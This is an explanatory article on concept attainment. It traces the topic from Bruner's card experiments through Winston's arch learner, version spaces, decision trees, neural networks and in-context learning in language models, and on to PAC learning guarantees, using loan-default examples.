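# Concept attainment in learning systems: what it means for a model to acquire a concept

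## What is concept attainment?

Concept attainment is the task of learning, from labelled examples, a rule that sorts new cases into a category. A child does this when she learns from a parent's corrections which animals are dogs, and a bank's software does it when it learns from past loans which new borrowers are likely to default. Psychologists named the task in the mid-twentieth century, and machine learning researchers adopted the name, though they now more often call it supervised classification.

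*Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) gives a definition of concept attainment that still holds. The world is already divided into at least two categories, and the learner must find "a description useful for predicting the category of a previously unseen instance". In the paper's weather example, the categories are rain and no rain, and the learner sees a series of days with their barometer readings, winds, temperatures and humidity. It might describe rainy days as those with a low barometer and either high winds or both low temperature and high humidity. Even a complete list of past rainy days would not be enough, because it doesn't predict whether it will rain tomorrow.

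Concept attainment differs from concept formation because the categories are fixed in advance, whereas in concept formation the learner also has to decide where the line between them runs. Schlimmer and Granger call deciding which objects belong together clustering, as when someone at a zoo separates the dangerous animals from the docile ones, and they note that every concept attainment system assumes somebody has already done this. Not all writers keep the two terms apart. Kendler and Kendler's encyclopedia article *Concept Formation* describes experiments in which the experimenter had fixed the categories beforehand. But the difference matters a good deal for machines, because a system that only attains concepts uses categories that someone else chose. If that person has put a harmless animal among the dangerous ones, the system's task does not include checking the decision.

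### The card experiments

Early psychologists studied concepts by introspection, training observers to report on their own conscious experience. The reports were unreliable, and observers in one laboratory could not detect mental elements that observers in another had described. Clark Hull's doctoral thesis of 1920, as Kendler and Kendler recount, replaced the reports with a test of behaviour. Hull had college students learn a sound for each of 36 Chinese characters. The characters fell into six groups, and all the characters in a group shared a sound and a component called a radical. The students thought they were only memorising. Hull then showed them new characters containing the same radicals. A student who had learned which sound went with each radical could name the new characters at once, but one who had memorised 36 separate pairs would have to guess. On the first trial 27 per cent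 of the answers were correct, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing among six sounds, so the students had learned the concepts only in part.

By 1948 the psychologist Edna Heidbreder was publishing a series of papers titled *The Attainment of Concepts*. Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin made the topic popular with their book *A Study of Thinking* (1956). They objected that in experiments like Hull's, a subject who thinks he is memorising has no reason to search for what defines the category. They wanted to observe that search, so they designed a task to reveal as many of the subject's decisions as possible.

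The task uses a deck of cards. Each card has four attributes with three possible values apiece, which Carbonaro (1997), in *Recasting Bruner in a Connectionist Framework*, lists as shape (cross, circle or square), colour (green, black or red), number of objects (one, two or three) and number of borders (one, two or three). Every combination occurs once, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 cards. Lyle (1974), in *Psychological Differentiation and Strategy Choice in Bruner's Concept Attainment Tasks*, sets out the procedure. The experimenter has a rule in mind, for instance "all cards containing three green objects", lays out the whole deck and points to one card that fits the rule, the focus card. The subject picks another card, and the experimenter says whether it fits. That yes or no is all the information the subject gets. After each answer the subject may try to state the rule, and the game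 goes on until he states it correctly. (In a second version of the task the experimenter chooses the order of the cards, and the subject can only watch.)

If the subject knows that the rule is conjunctive, meaning that it joins its conditions with "and", there are 255 possible rules. For each of the four attributes, the rule either requires one of three values or leaves the attribute open, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations, including the empty rule that every card satisfies, which is excluded. Any value the rule requires must be one that the focus card has, so the subject only needs to find out which attributes the rule mentions. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 15 possible rules.

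Bruner and his colleagues described several strategies for getting from fifteen rules to one. By a strategy they meant a pattern of decisions about gathering, keeping and using information. In conservative focusing the subject changes a single attribute of the focus card at a time. A "no" shows that the attribute he changed belongs to the rule, and a "yes" shows that it is irrelevant. Here is a run in which the focus card has three green squares and one border, and the hidden rule is "three green objects":

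| Card the subject picks | Attribute that differs from the focus card | Answer | Conclusion | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two green squares, one border | Number | No | Number matters | 8 |
| Three red squares, one border | Colour | No | Colour matters | 4 |
| Three green circles, one border | Shape | Yes | Shape is irrelevant | 2 |
| Three green squares, two borders | Borders | Yes | Borders are irrelevant | 1 |

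Four choices are enough to identify whichever of the fifteen rules the experimenter has in mind, and the subject never has to remember a list of rules. He can also gamble by changing two attributes at once, such as shape and borders. If he hears "yes", he has ruled out both with one card. If he hears "no", he learns only that at least one of them matters, and he has to test them separately.

Scanning works on whole rules instead of single attributes. In simultaneous scanning, the subject keeps all fifteen candidates in mind and picks cards that eliminate as many as possible. This is so demanding that, according to Lyle, Bruner's group could not find subjects who did it. In successive scanning, the subject guesses one rule, tests it, and revises it when it fails. Lyle suspected that the list of strategies was incomplete, and in a pilot study found that 16 of 29 subjects used a different one,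 looking for cards likely to get a "yes" and asking what those cards had in common. This is a natural way to learn, but it is logically weaker because two cards that fit the rule may share a value, such as one border, that has nothing to do with the rule.

### Concepts as functions

The card game has every part of the machine learning definition of a concept. An instance is one case the learner has to classify, here a card. An attribute is a feature used to describe instances. A label is the "yes" or "no" attached to an instance, and an instance with its label is an example. If *X* is the set of all instances, a concept is a function *c* from *X* to {0, 1} that returns 1 for each instance that falls under the concept and 0 for the rest. The extension of the concept is the set of instances for which *c* returns 1. The extension of "three green objects" contains nine cards, since shape and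 borders can vary.

The learner receives examples (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), where each *x* is an instance and each *y* its label, and produces a function *h*. The learner has attained the concept *c* to the extent that *h* agrees with *c* on instances that were not among the examples.

Two different descriptions can have the same extension. Suppose someone removes every red circle and every black circle from the deck. "Circle" and "green circle" then pick out the same cards, so no answer about the remaining cards could reveal which of the two a subject has learned. If the missing cards are returned, only "circle" applies to them. On this definition, therefore, whether two learners have the same concept depends on which instances *X* includes.

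The attributes also do not always determine whether an instance is positive. Schlimmer and Granger point out that high winds and a low barometer only sometimes lead to rain, so no function of those attributes can classify every day correctly. Their program, STAGGER, computes the odds that an instance is positive. Many later systems also produce a score, which their users turn into a decision by choosing a cut-off.

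### What the definition leaves out

In a passage that Lyle quotes, Bruner, Goodnow and Austin define a concept as a network of inferences that takes a person from the properties they can observe to the identity of the thing, and from there to properties they have not observed. Lyle illustrates this with an apple. Someone sees that an object is red, shiny and roundish and has a stem, concludes that it is an apple, and then expects it to be good to eat, to have brown seeds in the middle and to bruise if it falls. This definition is richer than a function from instances to answers, because a membership function covers only the step from the visible properties to "apple".

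In *Concepts*, a textbook chapter on the psychology of categories, Levering and Kurtz add communication and explanation to the uses of a concept. A person who classifies something as an apple can ask a friend to pass it, or can guess that a diner who orders an apple in place of fries is trying to be healthy. People also use explanations to classify. They may conclude that a fully clothed man in a swimming pool is drunk because that would explain what they see, even if he doesn't look like any drunk person they have met. Few human categories are as sharply defined as the card rules. Levering and Kurtz report experiments in which people rated 4 a better example of an even number than 34, and others in which people were willing to call a woman without grandchildren a grandmother.

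Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, an entry in an encyclopedia of cognitive science, distinguishes what a thinker applies a concept to from what the concept refers to. Someone may believe that arthritis can occur in the muscles. On the philosophical account that Shea describes, this person's concept still refers to inflammation of the joints, so applying it to a sore thigh is a mistake. We cannot identify such a mistake from the function *h* alone, because *h* consists of whatever answers the system gives. To call one of those answers wrong, we have to compare *h* with another function and say why that function sets the standard.

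The functional definition is still useful because it is precise, applies equally to people and programs, and lets an experimenter measure success. But a system can attain a concept in this technical sense while lacking most of what a person who understands the word has.

### Intended, labelled and learned concepts

We can judge the concept a trained system has learned against either the intended concept or the labelled concept, which people easily confuse. The intended concept is the one the designers want the system to apply. The labelled concept is the category the training labels record. The learned concept is the rule the system actually applies, including to cases unlike its training data.

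In the card game, the concept the experimenter intends, the concept the labels record, and the concept the subject learns can all be the same. The experimenter chooses the rule and gives the answers, so the labels match his intended concept unless he makes a mistake. The subject has to state his rule aloud before the game ends, so the experimenter also finds out what the subject has learned. Outside the laboratory, both safeguards usually fail.

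A gap between the intended concept and the labelled one arises before training starts. The designers may record something closely related because they cannot observe what they care about, or the labellers may understand the category differently from the designers. These differences are consistent, so more labels of the same kind will not remove them. Occasional mistakes, such as a tired clerk ticking the wrong box, add noise to the labels, but the category being labelled is still the intended one.

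The concept a model learns can differ from the one used to label its training examples, because the examples cover only some of the instances. Carbonaro trained a neural network (a program that adjusts many numerical connections until its outputs match the labels) on images of Bruner's cards. A network with a single yes-or-no output could not generalise to cards outside its training set. When Carbonaro added outputs for the card's attributes, such as colour and shape, the network learned faster and classified new cards better. But it also put cards with shapes it had never seen into the same class as familiar cards with similar attributes, which Carbonaro calls overgeneralising. Whether such an answer is wrong depends on the intended concept. A card with three green stars fits "three green objects" but not "three green squares", and a training deck without stars provides no label for that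 card.

Designers commonly test a system by holding back some labelled examples and counting how often its answers match the labels. This measures how well the learned concept agrees with the labelled one on cases that resemble the training data. A system can get a perfect score however far the labels are from what the designers meant.

Labels for default risk, the chance that a borrower will fail to repay, come from later events. The instance is a loan application, and its attributes might include income, existing debts and past payments. The lender can't label the application when it arrives, so it waits, perhaps for two years, and then records whether the borrower fell seriously behind. Once the lender has defined "seriously behind", two clerks with the same records should give the same label. It is less clear what the lender can infer about the applicant from that label. Of two people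 with identical applications, one may lose a job and default while the other keeps working and pays, and the data don't include the risk each posed when they applied. The lender may also have meant to identify people who cannot afford the loan, and they are not always the same people who miss payments.

Labels for consent come from people's judgement. Suppose that designers want a system to tell whether a person in a described encounter agreed to what happened. The instance is the description, and the designers ask people, called annotators, to read it and answer yes or no. No later event will show who was right. The annotators have to apply a norm, and they may disagree about whether it requires explicit agreement or only willing behaviour, and whether a "yes" still counts after repeated pressure. Two careful readers can agree on every fact in the description and still give opposite labels,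 so not all of their disagreement is noise. The designers may not have settled these questions either, in which case the intended concept is itself partly undefined. If they train the system on the majority answer, the labelled concept is the norm that prevailed among those annotators, and a different group could have produced a different one.

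## How does a program learn a concept from examples?

The subjects in the card experiments narrowed down a set of possible rules by asking about one card after another, and a program can learn a concept in much the same way. The rules a learner can represent make up its hypothesis space, and learning is a search through that space for a rule that agrees with the examples. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out this view in *Generalization as Search* (1982), which showed that several seemingly different learning programs searched the same kind of space in different ways.

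The space of rules is ordered by generality, so the learner doesn't have to try rules at random. One rule is more general than another if it covers every instance the other covers and more. "Irregular work" is more general than "irregular work and high debt", but neither "irregular work" nor "high debt" is more general than the other, since each covers applicants that the other leaves out. If the learner's current rule misses a positive example, the learner has to move to a more general rule, and if it covers a negative example, to a more specific one. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, traces this ordering to Aristotle, whose followers got from "human" to "mammal" by ignoring what sets humans apart from tigers and dogs. Each such step leaves a concept with fewer defining properties that covers more things.

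### Winston's arches

In 1970 Patrick Winston wrote an MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, about a program that learned to recognise simple structures made of children's blocks. The program turned each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as one block supporting or touching another. Winston had built these relations into the program. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) describe a run in which a teacher uses four scenes to teach the program what an arch is.

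The first scene is an ordinary arch, two upright blocks with a brick across the top, and the program stores its description as a first model. In the second scene the uprights touch, and the teacher says that this is not an arch. The program compares the two networks, finds that contact is the main difference, and marks its model so that the uprights must not touch. In the third scene the uprights no longer support the top block. The teacher again says that this is not an arch, and the program marks support as required. The fourth scene is an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick, so the program has to loosen its model. It replaces "brick" with "prism", the smallest class it already has that contains both shapes, rather than with "brick or wedge". A pyramid would have required the broader class "object". The model now defines an arch as a prism supported by two upright blocks that do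 not touch.

Winston called negative examples like the second and third scenes near misses, because they differ from the current model in only one respect. The program can therefore tell which difference matters. If the teacher had pointed to a single ball and said that it was not an arch, the program could not have worked out whether the missing uprights, the missing support or the missing gap mattered. Bruner's subjects had the same problem when they changed two attributes of a card at once and were told "no".

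Winston told a class at MIT forty years later, in *Lecture 15*, that examples always generalise the model and near misses always specialise it. He also stressed that the program learns something definite from every case, whereas other methods need thousands of trials and learn very little from each.

This speed depends on the teacher, who has to know the program's current description of an arch to choose a scene that differs from it in one respect. Minsky and Papert admit that the concept the program learns depends on the examples, their order and the concepts it already has, and that a bad order could put it "irreparably off the track". Ryszard Michalski, at the University of Illinois, used much the same operations without a teacher. His program took all the positive and negative examples together and started from a description of one positive example. It loosened and tightened that description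 in many ways and kept the few versions that best separated the two groups. Michalski applied it to soybean diseases, and Winston reports that its descriptions were better than those in the plant pathology books.

### Version spaces

Winston's program holds one model at a time, so if it generalises in the wrong direction it has to back up. Mitchell's method avoids this by keeping every rule that fits the examples so far, a set he called the version space. The program represents this set by storing only the most specific and most general rules that fit, because any rule between them in the ordering from specific to general also fits.

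Suppose a lender describes loan applicants by three attributes: work (steady or irregular), debt (low or high) and payment history (clean or missed payments). The lender wants a rule that covers the applicants who will default, and the program considers only conjunctions. We count the rules as we did for the cards, but include the rule that covers everybody, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Adding a rule that covers nobody makes 28.

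| Example | Most specific rule that fits | Most general rule that fits | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Nobody defaults | Everybody defaults | 28 |
| Irregular, high, missed: defaulted | Irregular, high debt and missed payments | Everybody defaults | 8 |
| Irregular, high, clean: defaulted | Irregular and high debt | Everybody defaults | 4 |
| Steady, high, clean: repaid | Irregular and high debt | Irregular | 2 |

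The first defaulter raises the lower bound from "nobody" to a rule that describes exactly that applicant. The second defaulter, unlike the first, has a clean history, so the program drops the condition on history. Four rules now fit: "irregular and high debt", "irregular", "high debt", and "everybody defaults".

The third applicant repaid, so the program has to lower the upper bound until it excludes her. Adding any one of three conditions would do this: irregular work, low debt or missed payments. But requiring low debt would wrongly exclude both known defaulters, and requiring missed payments would wrongly exclude the second. That leaves irregular work, and two rules remain, "irregular and high debt" and "irregular".

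The program can already classify some applicants it has never seen, because both rules predict that anyone with steady work will repay, whatever their debt and history. The rules differ only on applicants with irregular work and low debt, so one such case is enough to choose between them. If that applicant defaults, the rule is "irregular", and if she repays, it is "irregular and high debt". Until then, the program can report that the examples fit both rules.

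The example also shows how informative a near miss can be. The applicant who repaid differed from the second defaulter only in having steady work, and her label cut four rules to two. If she had also had low debt, her label would have eliminated only the rule on which everybody defaults, leaving three. The examples would then have shown that work or debt mattered, but not which.

In *Analysis of an Extended Concept-Learning Task*, Young, Plotkin and Linz applied the idea of two bounds to the materials Winston had used. In their algorithm, positive examples move only the lower bound and negative examples move only the upper one. They showed that the order in which the teacher presents the examples does not affect the result, which removes one of the weaknesses Minsky and Papert had admitted. They also argued that Winston's program was an attempt at the focusing strategy Bruner's group had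 described in people.

### Why a learner needs a bias

The program could make a prediction about everyone with steady work after seeing three applicants because the lender restricted it to conjunctions. In a 1980 paper, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Mitchell asked what would happen if a learner had no such restriction.

With three two-valued attributes there are eight possible applicants. If any rule is allowed, it can assign yes or no to each applicant independently, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, only 28 of which are conjunctions. Three labelled applicants fix three of the eight assignments and leave 2⁵ = 32 rules that fit. For an applicant the program has not seen, say one with steady work, low debt and a clean history, sixteen of these rules predict default and sixteen predict repayment. The same is true of every other unseen applicant, because each rule that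 fits the examples can be paired with another that differs only on that applicant.

More examples don't help, because even with seven of the eight applicants labelled, two rules remain, and they differ on the eighth. The learner can only repeat the labels it already has. To label the eighth applicant, it needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the same examples.

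Preferring the simplest rule that fits is itself a bias, and so is judging some rules more probable than others. If the learner treats all 256 rules as equally probable, it gives every unseen applicant a 50 per cent chance of default. Mitchell's point applies to people as much as to programs, because a set of labelled cases logically implies nothing about a new case without some further assumption.

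The version-space method assumes that the right rule is a conjunction. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a textbook section, notes that people sometimes call the method unbiased because it adds no preference beyond its restricted language. But this restriction is strong. Suppose a fourth applicant, with steady work, low debt and missed payments, defaults. The only conjunction that covers all three defaulters is the empty one, which covers everybody, including the applicant who repaid, so no rule is left. A single wrong label can also empty the version space in this way. The truth might be "irregular work or missed payments", which fits all four cases, but the program cannot express "or". Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, called this a fundamental difficulty, since a learner cannot learn a concept that its language cannot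 describe. They proposed a framework in which the program would extend its own language.

### Decision trees

ID3, a program that Quinlan (1986) describes in detail in *Induction of Decision Trees*, has a different bias. A decision tree sorts instances by testing one attribute at a time, and each result determines the next test or the final label. Trees can represent any yes-or-no function of the attributes, including those with "or", so ID3 is not restricted to conjunctions. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* describes the bias of tree learning as a preference for functions with smaller trees.

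A teaching outline based on Quinlan's paper, *Learning a Decision Tree*, gives the steps. If all the examples have the same label, the program makes a leaf with that label and stops. Otherwise it picks an attribute, divides the examples according to their values for it, and repeats the procedure on each group. ID3 picks the attribute that leaves the groups least mixed. It measures how mixed a group is by its entropy,

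−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of positive examples. Entropy is 0 when all the labels in a group agree and 1 when they are evenly split.

The same three loan applicants, two defaulters and one who repaid, have an entropy of 0.92. Dividing them by debt changes nothing, because all three have high debt. Dividing them by history leaves one defaulter alone and the other two applicants in a mixed pair, for an average entropy of 0.67. Dividing them by work separates the defaulters from the applicant who repaid, which reduces the entropy to 0. ID3 therefore splits on work and stops, with the rule that applicants with irregular work default.

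So ID3 predicts that an applicant with irregular work and low debt will default, whereas Mitchell's program would have reported the case as ambiguous. The rule "irregular work and high debt" fits the three examples equally well, but it needs a tree with two questions instead of one. The examples don't show that the shorter tree is right about borrowers.

ID3's search adds a further bias because it picks one attribute at a time and doesn't look ahead. Suppose that people default when they have either irregular work or high debt but not both, and that the program has a label for each of the eight applicants. Work alone divides the defaulters evenly, and so does debt. Neither scores better than payment history, which is irrelevant, so ID3 may start with history, and if it does, it will build a tree twice as large as necessary.

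ID3 also needs all its examples at the start. *Incremental Induction of Decision Trees* (Utgoff, 1989) presents an algorithm that revises the tree as each new example arrives and still produces the tree ID3 would have built.

### Neural networks

All these programs depend on a person to supply the attributes. A loan form already lists them, but someone has to choose them for a photograph or a written account of an encounter. Deciding which attributes are relevant, and which objects have them, takes knowledge of the domain. Otsuka notes that extracting such knowledge from experts was one of the main obstacles in early AI research and became known as Feigenbaum's bottleneck.

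A neural network replaces the explicit search through rules with gradient descent. The network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. The simplest kind, with no layers between input and output, gives each applicant a score

*s* = *w*₁ · work + *w*₂ · debt + *w*₃ · history + *b*,

and turns the score into a probability *p* between 0 and 1. If *y* is the true label, 1 for default and 0 for repayment, each example changes each weight by a small multiple of (*y* − *p*) times the matching input. The constant *b* changes as though its input were always 1. A defaulter therefore pushes up the weights of the inputs that he has, and an applicant who repaid pushes them down. After many passes through the examples the probabilities come close to the labels. At no point does the program list the rules that fit or check whether more than one is left.

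The three loan applicants show the kind of bias this produces. Suppose an engineer codes irregular work, high debt and missed payments as 1 and their opposites as 0, and starts all the weights at zero. Every applicant in the examples has high debt, so the debt input is always 1, and the debt weight *w*₂ always changes by the same amount as *b*. The applicant who repaid had steady work and no missed payments, so her score is *w*₂ + *b*. She is classified correctly only if that sum is negative, and since the two numbers are always equal, both become negative. The trained network therefore gives an applicant with irregular work and low debt a higher chance of default than an otherwise identical applicant with high debt.

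If the engineer had coded low debt as 1 instead, the debt input would have been 0 in every example. Its weight would have stayed at zero, and the network would have ignored debt. Both versions classify the three known applicants correctly. They treat debt differently only because of how the engineer coded it, probably without thinking about it. In larger networks the bias comes from the arrangement of the layers, the starting weights and the training procedure, and researchers mostly have to discover it by experiment.

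Minsky and Papert had doubts about this approach. A simple network might learn to recognise squares, or circles, but the same network would probably fail to learn "circles or squares", and it could not describe a circle inside a square. Adding layers was the obvious remedy, but they suspected, but could not prove, that no method of small local improvements would find good weights for the layered networks.

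That suspicion turned out to be wrong in practice. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, a way of calculating how each weight in a network contributes to the error, lets gradient descent train networks with several layers. Such networks learn their own features. Otsuka describes how they turn each input into a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a many-dimensional space, so that similar inputs are close together. A concept then corresponds to a cluster of points, which may have no sharp edge, whereas in Winston's program a concept is a description with required and forbidden parts.

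Minsky and Papert's other complaint, which has held up better, was that training produces only an array of numbers, none of which has a separate meaning because the effect of each depends on all the others. A teacher can read Winston's description of an arch and see what is missing from it, but nobody can do that with the weights of a large network.

### Language models

A language model is a large neural network first trained to predict the next token in a text, which may be a word or part of one. Nobody labels anything as a case of default or consent. The model picks up such categories because they help it to predict. Different words tend to follow "she had missed four payments" than follow "she had paid off the loan", and a network that represents the two borrowers differently makes fewer errors. Even small networks learn a good deal this way. Otsuka cites word2vec, a three-layer network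 from 2013 that placed words with similar meanings near one another after training on a modest corpus.

Text prediction is not concept attainment in the strict sense, because no one has fixed the categories in advance. The model learns a word from the usage of many writers, who don't all apply it to the same cases. A lender may count a borrower as in default after ninety days without payment, while a journalist may use "default" for any missed instalment. Designers who want one particular category have to show the model which one they mean.

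Designers can do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples. They give the model a description of a case, compare its answer with the label, and adjust the weights by gradient descent as before. The weights already separate many kinds of borrower and encounter, so the model usually needs far fewer labels than a network that starts from random weights. The earlier training now supplies much of the inductive bias.

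Designers can also put a few labelled cases in the prompt, followed by a new case, and let the model continue the pattern. In this procedure, called in-context learning, the weights stay fixed and the examples affect only the network's activity while it processes that prompt. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in such prompts with random ones and found that accuracy on many classification tasks fell only slightly. By contrast, random labels would soon have emptied Mitchell's version space. The models they tested seem to have used the examples largely to recognise a familiar task, and to have learned little from the labels.

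Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied how twelve language models learn from examples in a prompt by comparing two kinds of attention head. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the prompt and copy what came after it. Function vector heads produce a compact internal representation of the task the examples illustrate. Disabling each kind in turn showed that performance depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models. This suggests that the models do something closer to forming and applying a rule than to looking up the most similar example.

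The rule a model forms can depend on whether it learns from the prompt or from fine-tuning. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) gave models invented facts, which could not have been in their pretraining data, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. With the same information, the models drew several kinds of inference more flexibly from the prompt, such as reversing a stated relation. The study mostly used facts and relations rather than labelled categories, so it is only indirect evidence about concept learning, but it indicates that one model can have different inductive biases in the two settings.

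Researchers also disagree about how far in-context learning generalises. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that it is learning in the mathematical sense. But in his experiments, accuracy varied widely between tasks with similar formal structure, and he concludes that its ability to generalise to unfamiliar tasks is limited.

The loan example suggests why familiarity might matter. Mitchell's program would reach the same two rules if the lender renamed the attributes A, B and C, because it uses only the pattern of values. A language model given the three applicants in a prompt has already learned from a great deal of writing about debt, so it may give a confident answer about someone with irregular work and low debt, even though the examples don't settle that case. A designer can check for this by replacing the attribute names with invented words and asking again.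 If the answer changes, the model was relying on what it had already learned about borrowers as well as on the three cases.

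## What do examples guarantee about the concept learned?

Mitchell's argument shows that labelled cases do not logically imply the label of any other case. There can still be good reason to trust a learned rule if the examples are a random sample of the cases it will be applied to, and if the learner chose the rule from a limited set. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) turned this idea into a definition of successful learning that most later theory uses.

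Even a sensible learner can go wrong in two ways. By bad luck, the sample may be unrepresentative and fit a poor rule. Even a good sample will leave out some uncommon cases, on which the rule may be wrong. Valiant's criterion limits both risks. The target is the concept that produces the labels, and a rule's error is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a new case from the same source. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it draws a sample that leads it to a rule with error at most ε. Later writers named this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. The learner has to succeed whichever concept in the class is the target and however common or rare the different kinds of case are.

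Valiant used a single number for both limits and was stricter in two respects. The learned program could miss a few positive cases but could never accept a negative one, and the learner had to find the program in a reasonable computing time. The version in general use, which counts mistakes in both directions, appears in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, a 1989 paper by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues.

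### How many examples are enough

Suppose the hypothesis space *H* is finite and contains the target, and the learner outputs any rule in *H* that fits all its examples. Then a sample of

*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))

examples is enough to meet the criterion, where |*H*| is the number of rules.

To prove the bound, call a rule bad if its error is more than ε. A bad rule gives the right answer on one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits *m* independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |*H*| e^(−ε*m*). Setting this equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the bound. If no bad rule fits the sample, every rule that fits has error at most ε, so it doesn't matter how the learner chooses among them.

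The size of *H* matters because each additional rule is another chance for a bad rule to fit the examples by luck. Suppose a lender describes applicants by ten two-valued attributes, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible descriptions, and sets both ε and δ to 0.05. The same count as before gives 3¹⁰ + 1 = 59,050 conjunctions, including the rule that covers nobody.

| Rules the program may choose among | Number of rules | Examples that suffice |
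|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions of at most two conditions | 201 | 166 |
| All conjunctions | 59,050 | 280 |
| Any rule at all | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 14,256 |

The logarithm makes the first two numbers close, although one space is almost three hundred times the size of the other. It also means that higher confidence requires relatively few extra examples. If the lender reduces δ from 0.05 to 0.001, the conjunctions need 358 examples instead of 280. Greater accuracy requires more, since halving ε doubles the number.

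With no restriction on the rules, the bound is about fourteen times the number of distinct applicants. The sample can be that large because the lender draws applicants at random, so the same combination of attributes can come up repeatedly. But a program with that many examples would mostly be looking up applicants it had already seen. Even a clever learner couldn't manage with far fewer examples, although the bound only establishes how many are enough. The reason involves a different way of measuring a hypothesis space.

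### Infinite hypothesis spaces

Many useful spaces contain infinitely many rules. Blumer and colleagues give the example of a man of medium build, defined as weighing between 150 and 185 pounds and standing between 5 feet 4 inches and 6 feet tall. On a graph of weight against height, this concept is a rectangle. There are infinitely many possible rectangles, so the bound above cannot be used.

A learner can nevertheless do well by drawing the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so its only mistakes are to leave out some men near the edges. We can draw a strip just inside each edge of the true rectangle, wide enough that a random man falls in it with probability ε/4. If at least one example lands in each strip, the learner's rectangle reaches into all four, and its error is below ε. The chance that some strip is still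 empty after *m* examples is at most 4(1 − ε/4)^*m*, so (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough. When ε and δ are both 0.05, that is 351 examples.

The general measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of instances that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each rule picks out an interval on a line, such as incomes between two limits. For any two incomes, some interval contains both, neither, or only the one you choose. For three incomes, no interval contains the lowest and the highest but not the middle one, so the VC dimension of intervals is 2. For rectangles it is 4, and for the simple networks of the last section, used with a cut-off, it is one more than the number of inputs.

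Blumer and colleagues proved that some learner can meet the criterion for a class of concepts exactly when the VC dimension of the class is finite (leaving aside a technical condition). The number of examples needed grows in proportion to that dimension, and they proved a minimum that holds for every learner. If rules may label 1,024 applicants in any way, the class of rules has a VC dimension of 1,024, and with ε and δ at 0.05 every learner needs more than 824 examples to meet the criterion. This quantifies Mitchell's argument, because it shows that a learner that may choose any rule has to see most of the possible cases before anything can be guaranteed about the rest.

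Bounds based on the VC dimension are often far too loose to explain how well large neural networks do on new cases, so the networks' accuracy has to come from some bias that the VC dimension doesn't capture.

Even with enough examples, a program may not be able to find the rule. Valiant pointed out that anyone with the key can easily compute a secure cipher, but an attacker who has seen many messages and their encrypted versions cannot feasibly work out the function that connects them, even approximately. If secure ciphers exist, there are simple functions that no practical program can learn from examples. Valiant concluded that the only way to teach complicated concepts might be to build them up from simple ones, with a teacher who identifies, names and orders the steps.

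### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. If a lender trains a program on people who applied at its city branches and then uses it for online applicants, a rule that fits the sample could still be bad for online applicants, and the theorem gives no limit on its error for them.

The proof also assumes that the target concept determines the labels, so its guarantee covers the labelled concept, whether or not it is the intended one. A lender who labels applicants by missed payments gets a guarantee about missed payments, and designers who train a system on annotators' majority answers about consent get a guarantee about those answers.

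The guarantee also requires the target to be in *H*. In practice, there may be no rule that fits every example, because two applicants with identical forms can have different outcomes. The theory then gives a weaker guarantee, that each rule's error rate on the sample is close to its true error rate. This requires more examples, with the number growing in proportion to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For the 59,050 conjunctions, about 2,935 examples are enough to bring every rule's observed error rate within five percentage points of its true error rate. The learner can then choose a rule with an error rate close to that of the best conjunction, but even the best conjunction may not be accurate.

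### Wrong about every member of a group

Error in this theory is an average over all cases, so a rule can meet the guarantee and still be wrong about every case in a small group.

Suppose that people with irregular work default unless they have a guarantor, someone who has promised to repay if they don't. The target concept is then "irregular work and no guarantor". Suppose also that one applicant in 500 has both irregular work and a guarantor. In a random sample of 280 applicants, the chance that no such person appears is 0.998²⁸⁰, or about 57 per cent. When that happens, the simpler rule "irregular work" also fits the sample. A program that selects the shorter of two rules that fit will select this one, and will wrongly predict default for every irregular worker with a guarantor.

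This rule's error is 0.2 per cent, far below the 5 per cent that the lender asked for. A test on a few hundred new applicants would probably reveal no errors. The lender would need about 1,500 examples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one member of the group. To exclude such a rule with the bound, the lender would have to set ε at 0.002, which requires 6,991 examples.

No improvement in the learner would remove the problem. To prove one of their lower limits, Blumer and colleagues consider only two kinds of case, a common one and a rare one with probability ε, and two possible targets that differ only on the rare one. If every example is of the common kind, the learner has no basis for choosing between the targets. At ε = δ = 0.05, this happens too often with fewer than 57 examples.

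Valiant uses an urn of marbles to show what a random sample can be relied on to contain. If the marbles come in ten types, about 2,900 random draws are enough to make us 99 per cent sure that the types not yet drawn make up less than 1 per cent of the urn. This holds regardless of how common each type is. But it limits only the missing types' combined share, so several types could be missing. If the types are kinds of borrower, or kinds of encounter that a consent classifier has to judge, the missing ones are likely to be rare. A designer who cares about a particular group has to sample it separately and measure the error on that group alone.

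### Green and grue

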